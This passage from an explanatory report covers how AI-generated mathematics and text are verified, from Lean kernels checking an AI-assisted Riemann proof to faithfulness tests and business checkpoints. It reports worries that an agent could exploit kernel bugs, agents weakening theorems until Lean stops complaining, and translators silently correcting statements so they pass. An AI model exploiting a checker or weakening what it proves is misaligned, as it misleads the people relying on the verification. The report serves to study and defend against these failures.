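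Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, responded by creating con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own reliability. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he explains that AI models had become very good at finding kernel bugs, and people had begun to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not yet seen an agent do this without being asked.

The proof about con-leche shows that everything the checker accepts has a model in set theory. Since nothing false can hold in such a model, the checker cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker and answers doubts about Lean's underlying logic. But it does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and prove that the translation,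 con-ron, follows the same procedure. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, considers it very unlikely that both languages' compilers have the same bug.

The check still relies partly on the official kernel, because that kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But for a false Riemann proof to be accepted this way, the official kernel would have to have wrongly accepted the proof about con-leche, con-leche would have to contain a real flaw, and the Riemann code would have to trigger exactly that flaw. The other kernels would also have to accept the false proof.

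Claude was involved at almost every stage. It helped find the Riemann proof, it wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used it to run their checks. This would be a serious problem if a language model were judging the proof, because the judge might share the generator's mistakes. It matters much less here because the official kernel and nanoda are older than con-leche, and Sutherland published the exported proof, so anyone can run a checker on it without using Claude.

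*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, from a group on the forum LessWrong, offers a bet that within a year an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass Comparator despite a flaw that experts take at least 48 hours to notice. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

### Checking without understanding

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step at that level is tiny. For example, if "A" and "if A, then B" are already established, the kernel accepts "B". This check doesn't depend on what A and B are about or why the author wanted B.

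A simpler case is the factorisation of 2^67 − 1 into 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding those factors was hard, but anyone who can multiply can check them, though the check doesn't show how to find them. The same principle applies to the Riemann proof, which had 1.5 million definitions and theorems to check instead of one multiplication, and people only had to understand its statement.

Mathematicians also want to understand the proof, and that is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the argument, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of several AI models. Two days after the release, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

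On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a much shorter proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it with six kernels, including con-ron, and all six accepted it within five hours. Once the kernels have accepted both proofs, the shorter one is no more certain, but more people have a computer that can check it, and someone might read it.

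### Three versions of one theorem

None of the kernels can check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The table illustrates this problem with three attempts to formalize the extreme value theorem, written out in words, for numbers a < b. The theorem is that a continuous function on a closed interval, one that includes its endpoints, reaches a largest value somewhere on that interval.

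| Version | Statement | Compiles | Has a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If f is continuous on the interval from a to b, endpoints included, there is a c in it such that f(x) ≤ f(c) for every x in it | Yes | Yes |
| False | The same, but with the endpoints left out of the interval | Yes | No |
| Trivial | If f is continuous on the interval from a to b, endpoints included, then for every x in it there is a c in it such that f(x) ≤ f(c) | Yes | Yes |

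The false version fails for f(x) = x between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints. The function gets arbitrarily close to 1 but has no largest value.

The trivial version uses almost the same words as the faithful one, but it lets c depend on x. Choosing c = x always works, since f(x) ≤ f(x). The statement therefore holds for every function, continuous or not, and does not imply that the function has a largest value.

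The false version cannot pass a proof checker, because nobody can prove it, but the trivial version can. A completed proof is therefore some evidence that the statement is right, since many slips in a definition make a theorem false. But it does not rule out a statement that is too weak.

Buzzard gives an example of the harmless kind. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is to state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it will compile.

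Sometimes the code isn't meant to prove the paper's main theorem. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the results. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these results does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw the paper and a successful check could easily assume that Lean had confirmed the conjecture.

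### How often a translation that compiles is wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI systems formalize a statement wrongly. They asked the systems to formalize 227 statements from four university textbooks, without proving them. Their own system was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib, request a draft from a specialized model, and test its code in Lean.

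The agent produced code that compiled for 198 of the statements, or 87.2%. Two judges from different model families, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then graded how faithful each translation was. Only 131 translations, or 57.7% of all the statements, got at least 9 out of 10 from both.

To test the judges, three people reviewed 59 translations by another system, Aristotle, without seeing the grades. The automatic check accepted a translation only if the code compiled and both judges approved it. Its verdict matched that of the majority of reviewers in 54 cases, or 91.5%. The reviewers confirmed 44 of its 46 acceptances but only 10 of its 13 rejections.

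The reviewers also checked all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges. They found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. At least a quarter of the translations that compiled were therefore wrong.

In one case the textbook says that a nonempty set of real square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The author obviously meant invertible matrices. Mathlib, however, gives every matrix an "inverse" and uses the zero matrix for those that have none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the agent's version but doesn't contain the identity, so the formal statement is false. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, and so did one of the three human reviewers.

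Using judges from different model families added little here. Across all the systems in the study, Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Zhang and colleagues warn that this agreement is not independent confirmation.

Feedback from Lean increased both the number of translations the judges accepted and the number that compiled but were rejected. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45. When it could test its code in Lean and revise it, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127, so the number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. The agent revised its code until Lean stopped reporting errors, which it could achieve by dropping or changing part of the theorem. Any revision loop carries this risk if the checker tests something easier than what the user cares about.

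The pattern reversed with newer models. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools and with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. Code compiled for about 95% of the statements, and the judge accepted 83% for each model. Two strong models reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but were rejected by the judge, and found translation errors in only 4. Most of the others were faithful translations that the judge had misread, or came from faulty textbook statements. Lean proved nine pairs of translations equivalent even though the judge had graded the two in each pair differently.

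These last figures are less certain than the human audits. Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations, nobody examined the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. But the direction is expected, since false alarms make up a growing share of any checker's rejections as the generator improves.

### Translating back, testing numbers and looking for empty hypotheses

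Because a single judge misses so much, newer systems combine checks that fail in different ways.

One of them is back-translation, in which an agent that has not seen the original puts the formal statement into plain English and a second agent compares the result with the original. Hiding the original guards against confirmation bias, as hiding the draft does in MARCH. ARc, by contrast, compares several translations of the same answer with one another. A careful back-translation of the trivial version of the extreme value theorem would read "for every x there is a c", which would make the difference from the original much easier to notice.

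In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) run two back-translations and two direct comparisons, with different models in each pair. A program first removes the comments from the code, since a comment such as "this is the extreme value theorem" could convince a model that the code states that theorem. Another agent examines each reported difference, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the translation.

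*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) adds two checks that don't rely on a language model's judgment. Mei and Douglas developed them while formalizing the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST.

The numerical check evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. For example, the library includes the formula Γ(z) × Γ(1 − z) = π / sin(πz), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. At z = 1/2, both sides equal π. If a translation had sin(z) instead of sin(πz), the right side would be about 6.55, and the program would report the mismatch. The check cannot detect that a translation covers too few cases. If the formal version held only for z between 0 and 1, both sides would still match at every sample point. The check also cannot test many statements because they contain nothing to calculate.

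The vacuity check looks for theorems that are true only because they have no real content. One cause is contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows, as in the airline's refund rules. To detect this, the program replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary statement about which nothing is known and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. Without a finished proof, the program can only test whether Lean's simplest proof methods can prove the theorem. If they can, the statement may be trivial.

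In one case, only the vacuity check caught the error. The reference work lists certain zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral in order of their distance from 0. The formal version ordered them by real part, with the smallest first. But their real parts get arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first, and the list that the theorem assumed cannot exist. Every language model that Mei and Douglas tried accepted the translation, and Lean accepted the proof.

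The next table compares the combined checks with a single direct judgment by GPT-5.5 on three sets of statements. "Wrong" and "correct" refer to the labels that came with each set.

| Statements | Wrong share of accepted: all checks | Wrong share of accepted: GPT-5.5 | Correct ones rejected: all checks | Correct ones rejected: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
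| ProofNet | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |
| *Beyond Compilation* | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |

The combined checks let through fewer errors but raised many more false alarms, so part of the improvement, though probably not all of it, comes from being stricter. LeanScorer, a method in which a language model judges a statement piece by piece, let through more errors than the combined checks on the first two sets and also rejected more correct statements. The first set is the least reliable test because Mei and Douglas developed their method on that material.

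Many of the apparent false alarms pointed to real defects. In the *Beyond Compilation* set, experts found defects in 61 of the statements labeled "correct". In 43 of these, the error was in the textbook statement, not the translation. For example, one textbook's bound for a whole class of functions fails for the exponential function. The formal version repeats this mistake exactly, so the language models were all right to judge it faithful, and only the numerical check flagged it.

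Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, test a translation by its consequences. A language model lists statements that should follow from the original theorem and others that should not, and Lean checks whether the same ones follow from the translation. On 2,183 examples, this method rejected 89.6% of the wrong translations and only 3.0% of the correct ones, while a language model acting as judge found 63.3% of the wrong ones.

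This method has a theoretical flaw. It treats two statements as equivalent if each implies the other, but in ordinary logic any two theorems imply each other because both are true. By that standard, the trivial version of the extreme value theorem is equivalent to the faithful one. The method works in practice, probably because Lean gets only 30 seconds per test, which is too little time to prove most consequences from scratch. When Zhang and colleagues compared translations in a similar way, they also required each proof to use the statement it started from, which addresses the problem more directly.

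### Errors added and errors silently corrected

A translation can go wrong by turning a correct statement into a false one, as with the matrices, or an incorrect statement into a true one. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error induction and the second silent correction.

The difference matters most when the aim is to check someone's reasoning. Suppose a student writes that a > b and b > c imply c > a, and a model translates the conclusion into Lean as "a > c". Lean proves the translated statement, so the student's mistake appears to have passed a rigorous check. Silent correction therefore leads to false acceptances, which are harder to notice than the false alarms that error induction produces.

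Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had checked. A language model changed each step slightly to make it wrong, which worked about 98% of the time. Eight systems then translated both versions into Lean, and a proof-search program tried to prove or refute each translation. The researchers counted a refuted translation of a correct step as error induction, and a proved translation of a wrong step as silent correction.

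One step assumed that 3^x = 5, and the researchers made the step wrong by changing a 45 in it to 51. The system Kimina had correctly treated x as a real number in the original step, but it made x a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption became impossible and the wrong conclusion followed from it. The result has the same form as the Fresnel theorem, and a vacuity check could catch it.

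All four specialised translation systems often made silent corrections. Goedel was best at preserving correct steps, but it made silent corrections most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialised systems do this because developers train them to produce Lean code that has a proof. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections much less often.

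The benchmark can only give a minimum for the number of unfaithful translations. A system that translated every correct step as "0 = 0" and every wrong one as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score without preserving any of the mathematics. The benchmark also misses errors when the program finds neither a proof nor a refutation.

In a library of true theorems, a correction to a statement can be welcome as long as somebody knows about it. Mei and Douglas log every change their agents make to a statement. If a paper contains a mistake that is fixed in the Lean version without notice, readers of the paper should be told that Lean has confirmed a different theorem.

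### Why the Riemann statement was easier to trust

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis avoided most of these problems because it was written before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year earlier, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it. Claude and Alpöge had to prove a statement that other people had written for other purposes, so they had no opportunity to weaken it, on purpose or by accident, and the challenge file confirmed that they had not.

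Mathematicians had also used the definitions behind the statement. Loeffler and Stoll's project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which relies on functions in the same family as the zeta function. If the formal zeta function had differed subtly from the standard one, some of this work would probably have failed.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues try to recreate this experience for new definitions. Before an agent uses one in a theorem, it lists well-known facts about the concept and tries to prove them, much as programmers write small tests for each part of a program. For example, if a definition of prime numbers included 1, the agent would fail to prove that every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, because adding another factor of 1 would give a different factorisation. A failed proof can also mean that the definition is right but awkward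 to use, so the agent then tries other versions.

The amount people have to read depends on the statement and the definitions behind it, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in two lines using Mathlib's existing definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions because Mathlib lacks the concepts it uses.

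The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. When he wrote his guide, he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

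## The work of designing and testing a checkpoint

Mathematicians who check a proof in Lean use a kernel that other people built and tested. A company that wants to check letters, reports or chatbot answers must build most of its checkpoint itself, starting with a list of what must be true of the output.

### Sorting the requirements

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to draft letters that tell customers the outcome of their travel claims. The table lists some of the insurer's requirements for these letters, the simplest check that can determine whether a letter meets each one, and what happens when a letter fails.

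| Requirement | Check | If the letter fails |
|---|---|---|
| The claim number, dates and amounts match the file | Code | Insert the values from the file |
| Every quotation appears word for word in the policy | Code | Return the letter to the model with the quotation marked |
| The decision follows from the policy's rules | Translation into logic, then a solver | Send it to a claims handler |
| The letter answers the customer's question | Language model | Revise once, then send it to a handler |
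| An unusual injury counts as "serious" under the policy | Person | The handler decides |

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *stop asking large language models to verify large language ...*, gives more examples of questions that need no judgment. Code can test whether a DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, leads anywhere, or whether a publication date falls within a set period.

Some requirements become unnecessary if the model never writes the text they apply to. Microsoft (2026) describes a system that turns log entries into a structured document. A registry marks the fields that need a model, such as the category of an entry. The model fills in only those, and code copies everything else from the original log. The insurer could likewise put the claim number into a template so that the model can't get it wrong.

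A program can also decide which requirements code can test. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents NSVIF, which checks whether a text follows a user's instructions. A language model extracts the separate requirements and decides which ones code can test. It writes a short program to test each of those, and a question for a language model to answer about each of the others. If the instructions ask for 200 words in a positive tone, code counts the words and a model judges the tone. The solver Z3 then combines the results.

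The researchers tested NSVIF on 820 texts, of which 429 broke at least one instruction. The table compares NSVIF with other ways of using the same model, GPT-4.1.

| Method | Wrong texts accepted, of 429 | Right texts rejected, of 391 |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the whole text | 347 | 2 |
| Same, with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 |
| Three model roles discuss the text | 117 | 60 |
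| Model judges each requirement, solver combines the verdicts | 81 | 49 |
| NSVIF: code tests what it can, model judges the rest | 23 | 18 |

The optimised prompt made the judge much stricter, but it also caused many more false alarms. Using code to check the countable requirements reduced both false alarms and missed errors. The test favours code because eight of its ten types of requirement are things like word counts and keywords, and GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. A newer model would probably do better.

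All 23 remaining false acceptances occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the text while passing it to the checking program, which then checked a version that followed the instructions. Using ordinary code to copy the text would prevent this.

Sorting requirements into the wrong groups can give worse results than not sorting them at all. The small model GPT-4o-mini put at least one requirement in the wrong group for 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, to test whether a text was about education, it wrote a program that searched for the word "education". With this model, NSVIF rejected about three-quarters of the correct texts and did worse overall than a plain judge. A company that sends the same kind of letter every day can avoid this problem by having people sort the requirements once.

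### What a model reviewer adds to exact code

Language models can often find errors that code could also find, so a designer could use one model for every check. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested this approach on argument graphs, which break a text into statements and record which ones support or undermine others. They made 404 defective graphs from 112 that people had drawn up, planting one structural defect in each: a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a link to a statement that does not exist, or a circle of statements that support one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed each graph three times.

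| | Exact code | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fields found at least once | 100% | 96% |
| Duplicate identifiers and broken links found | 100% | 100% |
| Circular support found | 100% | 97% |
| Correct graphs rejected | 0 of 112 | 11 of 112 |
| Correct graphs on which the three verdicts differed | 0% | 6.2% |
| Typical time per check | about 1 millisecond | 2.8 seconds |

The code's perfect results were expected, because the researchers chose defects that its rules already covered. The graphs had only three to ten statements each, and a model may miss more defects in larger ones.

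The reviewer was less accurate on correct graphs than on defective ones. If 50 of 1,000 graphs were defective, it would catch about 49 and reject about 93 good ones, so two out of three rejections would be mistakes. Many of its mistaken rejections involved exceptions, where it treated a statement that blocks an argument as one that supports it. The reviewer is also inconsistent, so somebody who resubmits a rejected graph unchanged may get it through.

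Neither checker could enforce an unwritten rule. In another test, a model had to name the type of each argument, but the specification didn't list the permitted names. The model used invalid names in 24 of 112 graphs, but made no such errors in fields that had a list of permitted values. Declaring the permitted values is therefore part of listing the requirements.

Bąba and Chudziak recommend running exact code on everything, a solver on whatever passes, and a model only on questions that neither can decide. Questions the model is uncertain about go to debate, and people settle what remains. Bąba and Chudziak have not yet tested the whole sequence, but putting the exact checks first adds almost no overhead and leaves less work for the later ones. HAIMEDA starts even earlier, checking the assessor's record before the model writes anything.

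### Checking the premises as well as the inference

Requirements that need logic bring an extra risk, because the model that translates an answer into logic may include the conclusion among the premises. If it translates a chatbot's answer about parental leave and lists "this employee qualifies" as a premise, the solver will confirm that the employee qualifies even if the leave rules don't support that conclusion.

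*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by restricting what the model may write. In the leave example, the model could state that the employee works full-time and has 18 months of service, but only a rule could produce the conclusion that the employee qualifies. The facts the model states can still be false, so a separate check compares them with the source document before the solver uses them. If repeated translations disagree, the system gives no answer.

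On 240 legal questions that require several linked rules, the best method without a solver was right 87.9% of the time. A single translation with a solver was right on 237 questions (98.8%), was wrong on two and left one open. Restricting the vocabulary and using two translations removed both wrong answers but raised the number left open from one to seven, with 233 right. Most of the improvement therefore came from the solver.

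The researchers measured the source check separately on questions about contracts, keeping the translations fixed and looking only at answers on which two translations agreed. With the model DeepSeek, the check withheld 63 of 252 wrong answers and 51 right ones. With Seed, it withheld only 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 right ones. The checker is also a language model, and it can misread a clause in the same way as the model that translated it.

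### After a rejection

A precise explanation of why an answer failed makes it much easier to revise. Su and colleagues had GPT-4.1 retry nine instructions it had failed to follow. When feedback from NSVIF identified the broken requirement, the model produced an acceptable text for all nine in fewer than five rounds. When it was told only that it had failed, three of the nine still failed after 15 rounds. Revision is safest when code does the checking, because a text that passes a word count has the right length, while one that passes a model's judgment after revision may only have become more persuasive.

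Another option is to release an unchecked answer with a warning. Using the Seed model, CPUNeSy withheld 22% of its answers to a set of medical calculations. When Seed answered those questions with reference material but no check, the share of all questions answered correctly rose from 72.5% to 90.1%. The unchecked answers were right about 80% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the checked ones, so users would need to know which kind they had received.

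InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* (2026) describes a benchmark of six methods for making model output more reliable. Voting and self-correction did not recover accuracy, since they only withheld doubtful records and did not correct them. Exact checks did better than paid models. The overall yield depended on how well the first step extracted the data. If that step gets 800 of 1,000 records right, even a perfect filter can release at most 800 correct ones. InfoQ therefore recommends improving the extraction before adding more checks, and replacing generated values with exact lookups where possible.

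Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, report figures for this tradeoff between yield and accuracy. Theoria rewrites a solution as a series of small steps. A citation, a calculation or a fact from the problem must justify each change from one step to the next, and a language model judges whether it covers the whole change. The researchers compared Theoria with two ordinary judges, Claude Opus and Codex (a GPT model), which assessed each solution as a whole. For most of the comparison, each of the three approved 105 of the 185 answers to a set of expert-level problems.

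| Which answers to release | Right among those released | Yield | Right answers released |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 83.8% | 100% | 155 |
| Those a single Opus judge approves, if it may abstain | 90.5% | 80.0% | 134 |
| Those at least one of the three approves | 89.3% | 75.7% | 125 |
| Those at least two of the three approve | 93.6% | 58.9% | 102 |
| Those Theoria approves | 91.4% | 56.8% | 96 |
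| Those all three approve | 97.0% | 36.2% | 65 |

Every filter made the released answers more accurate, but fewer right answers reached the user. The single Opus judge was nearly as accurate as Theoria and released 38 more right answers, but Theoria leaves a record that a person can inspect step by step.

At least one of the three methods approved a wrong answer on 15 problems, but all three did so on only two, which is encouraging for combining checkers. On the other 13, the methods that avoided the mistake withheld approval rather than finding the right answer, and each method withheld approval from 80 answers. Theoria and Codex shared four errors, as many as the two ordinary judges shared, so Theoria's different format may not explain the small overlap. The numbers are too low to settle this.

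### Planting errors on purpose

To find out what a checker misses, a team needs items whose correct verdict it already knows. It can take correct items, insert one error in each, and count how many errors the checker catches. It also has to leave some correct items unchanged to measure false alarms.

Planted errors are most informative when the team sorts them by type. Saldivar and Slivinski had GPT-5.5 check 95 proofs, each with one planted error, once using Theoria's steps and once judging the proof as a whole. The step-by-step method caught 90 errors and the whole-proof method caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where the step-by-step method caught 29 of 32 and the whole-proof method caught 20. Both methods caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors. An overall catch rate doesn't show these differences between error types, and it would change if the test contained more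 arithmetic errors and fewer hidden assumptions.

Their test included only 15 correct proofs, which is too few to measure false alarms. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, built a more complete test for systems that turn a business problem, such as planning deliveries at the lowest cost, into a mathematical model and code. It has three parts:

- 484 correct items, to measure false alarms
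- 1,266 items with planted errors, to see which types the checker finds
- 6,292 outputs from real language models, which experts labelled, to see how the checker copes with natural errors

Collecting natural errors is the most expensive part and the hardest to replace, because planted errors may differ from natural ones. A team with less money could plant most of its errors and collect natural ones from complaints and reviews as they turn up.

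Labelling also requires a good definition of "wrong". Researchers in this field usually check whether the code produces the right final number. But a model that turns "exactly two" into "at most two" can still get the right number on one example. Among outputs with the right number, up to 31.1% contained such an error, depending on the model that wrote them. A team that labelled those outputs as correct would count a good checker's objections as false alarms.

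### How many wrong items a test needs

A checker that accepts none of the wrong items in a test may still accept some later. Let p be its true false-acceptance rate. If the n wrong items in the test are independent, the chance that it accepts none of them is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit for p, at 95% confidence, is the value that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

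p ≈ 3/n.

If a checker accepts none of the n wrong items in a test, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its false-acceptance rate at about 3/n. To support a claim that a checker accepts fewer than 1% of wrong items, a test therefore needs about 300 wrong items and no false acceptances. If the checker accepts one, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs about 470 items.

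Only wrong items count towards n. The Ryanair test of ARc had only 18, so the limit is about 15% even though ARc missed none of them. The approximation gives 17% because it is less accurate for small n. The items also have to be independent, because three hundred letters with the same misplaced decimal point provide little more evidence than one.

Collecting natural errors is slow. If 5% of an insurer's letters are wrong, somebody has to read about 6,000 letters to find 300 wrong ones. Checking a sample of released letters takes less work, but it measures only how often released letters are wrong. CPUNeSy gave 233 answers to the legal questions and none was wrong, so by the same rule up to 1.3% of the answers it releases on such questions could be wrong. That figure is useful to the user, but it is weak evidence of how well the controls catch errors, because the solver made only two errors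 without them.

### Choosing a threshold

Many checkers give each answer a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be for the answer to pass. The decision depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a wrong letter costs the insurer $300 and a handler's review costs $6. Review is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 6/300, or 2%, provided the handler would find the error.

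The team can't simply rely on a model's own confidence to estimate the chance that an answer is wrong. It has to count how many labelled items with similar confidence scores were wrong. It should then test the chosen threshold on other items, because a threshold will look better on the items used to choose it.

Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to CPUNeSy's controls. On the 240 legal questions, the controls prevented two wrong answers but left six more questions open and used 145,422 more tokens. They are worth using if

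2 × (cost of a wrong answer) > 6 × (cost of an open question) + 145,422 × (price of a token).

If an open question costs $6 and a million tokens cost $5 (both figures are assumed), the right side comes to $36.73, with $36 for the open questions and 73 cents for computation. The controls would then pay for themselves if a wrong answer costs more than about $18.

### Retesting after a change

The test results apply to one combination of generator, checker, instructions and rules. A new generator may make errors that are harder to catch, and a repaired rule may wrongly reject answers that used to pass. The team therefore has to rerun the test after each change, including on items the checkpoint already handled correctly.

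Random variation can look like a real change. Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran the same model ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems without changing anything. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by at least 3 points. A team that investigated every 3-point change would often be investigating random variation.

Comparing the two runs item by item works better, and none of Arnob's pairs showed a significant difference in such a test. The test counts only the items on which the two versions disagree. In the test with planted errors, for example, Theoria caught 12 errors that the ordinary judge missed, and the judge caught one that Theoria missed. If the two methods were equally good, each of these 13 cases would be like a coin toss, and the chance of Theoria winning at least 12 would be 14 in 8,192, or 0.17%. A split of seven to six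 would have given no reason to prefer either method.

### A worked budget

The insurer can now estimate what its checkpoint will cost. All the figures here are assumptions. The insurer sends 10,000 letters a month, and 5% of the drafts are wrong. A language model checks each draft for $0.02, catching 80% of the wrong ones and rejecting 5% of the right ones. Each month, handlers who earn $60 an hour therefore review 400 wrong drafts and 475 right ones, spending six minutes on each. Before the launch, experts spend 60 hours on the requirements and rules and another 60 on a test set of 300 wrong and 300 right letters.

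| Monthly cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks | 10,000 × $0.02 | $200 |
| Review of rejected letters | 875 × $6 | $5,250 |
| Rules and test set | 120 hours × $60, spread over a year | $600 |
| Retesting and updates | 10 hours × $60 | $600 |
| Total | | $6,650 |

This comes to 67 cents per letter, or about $17 for each error caught. Having people review all 10,000 letters would cost $60,000. The checkpoint still lets 100 wrong letters through, about 1.1% of those it releases without review.

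People's time makes up 97% of the cost. A model at half the price would save $100 a month, whereas halving the false alarms would save about $1,425. It could therefore make sense to pay for a better checker, or to have experts spend more time on the rules. More expert time reduced ARc's false alarms in the Ryanair test.

Waiting time matters less for letters than for a chatbot. At 2.8 seconds each, 10,000 model checks take almost eight hours if they run one after another, but the insurer can run many at once. A customer in a chat has to wait for every check, and ARc's took 5 to 15 seconds on average. Running several checks on an answer at the same time cuts the wait to the time the slowest one takes, but it means paying for all of them, even when the first would have rejected the answer.

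A checkpoint becomes less cost-effective as the generator improves. If only 1% of the drafts were wrong, the same checker would catch 80 errors a month and reject 495 correct letters. The total cost would fall to $4,850, but each error caught would cost about $61 instead of $17. If a wrong letter costs the insurer $50, a checkpoint that saved money before the improvement would then lose money unless the insurer also reduced the false alarms.
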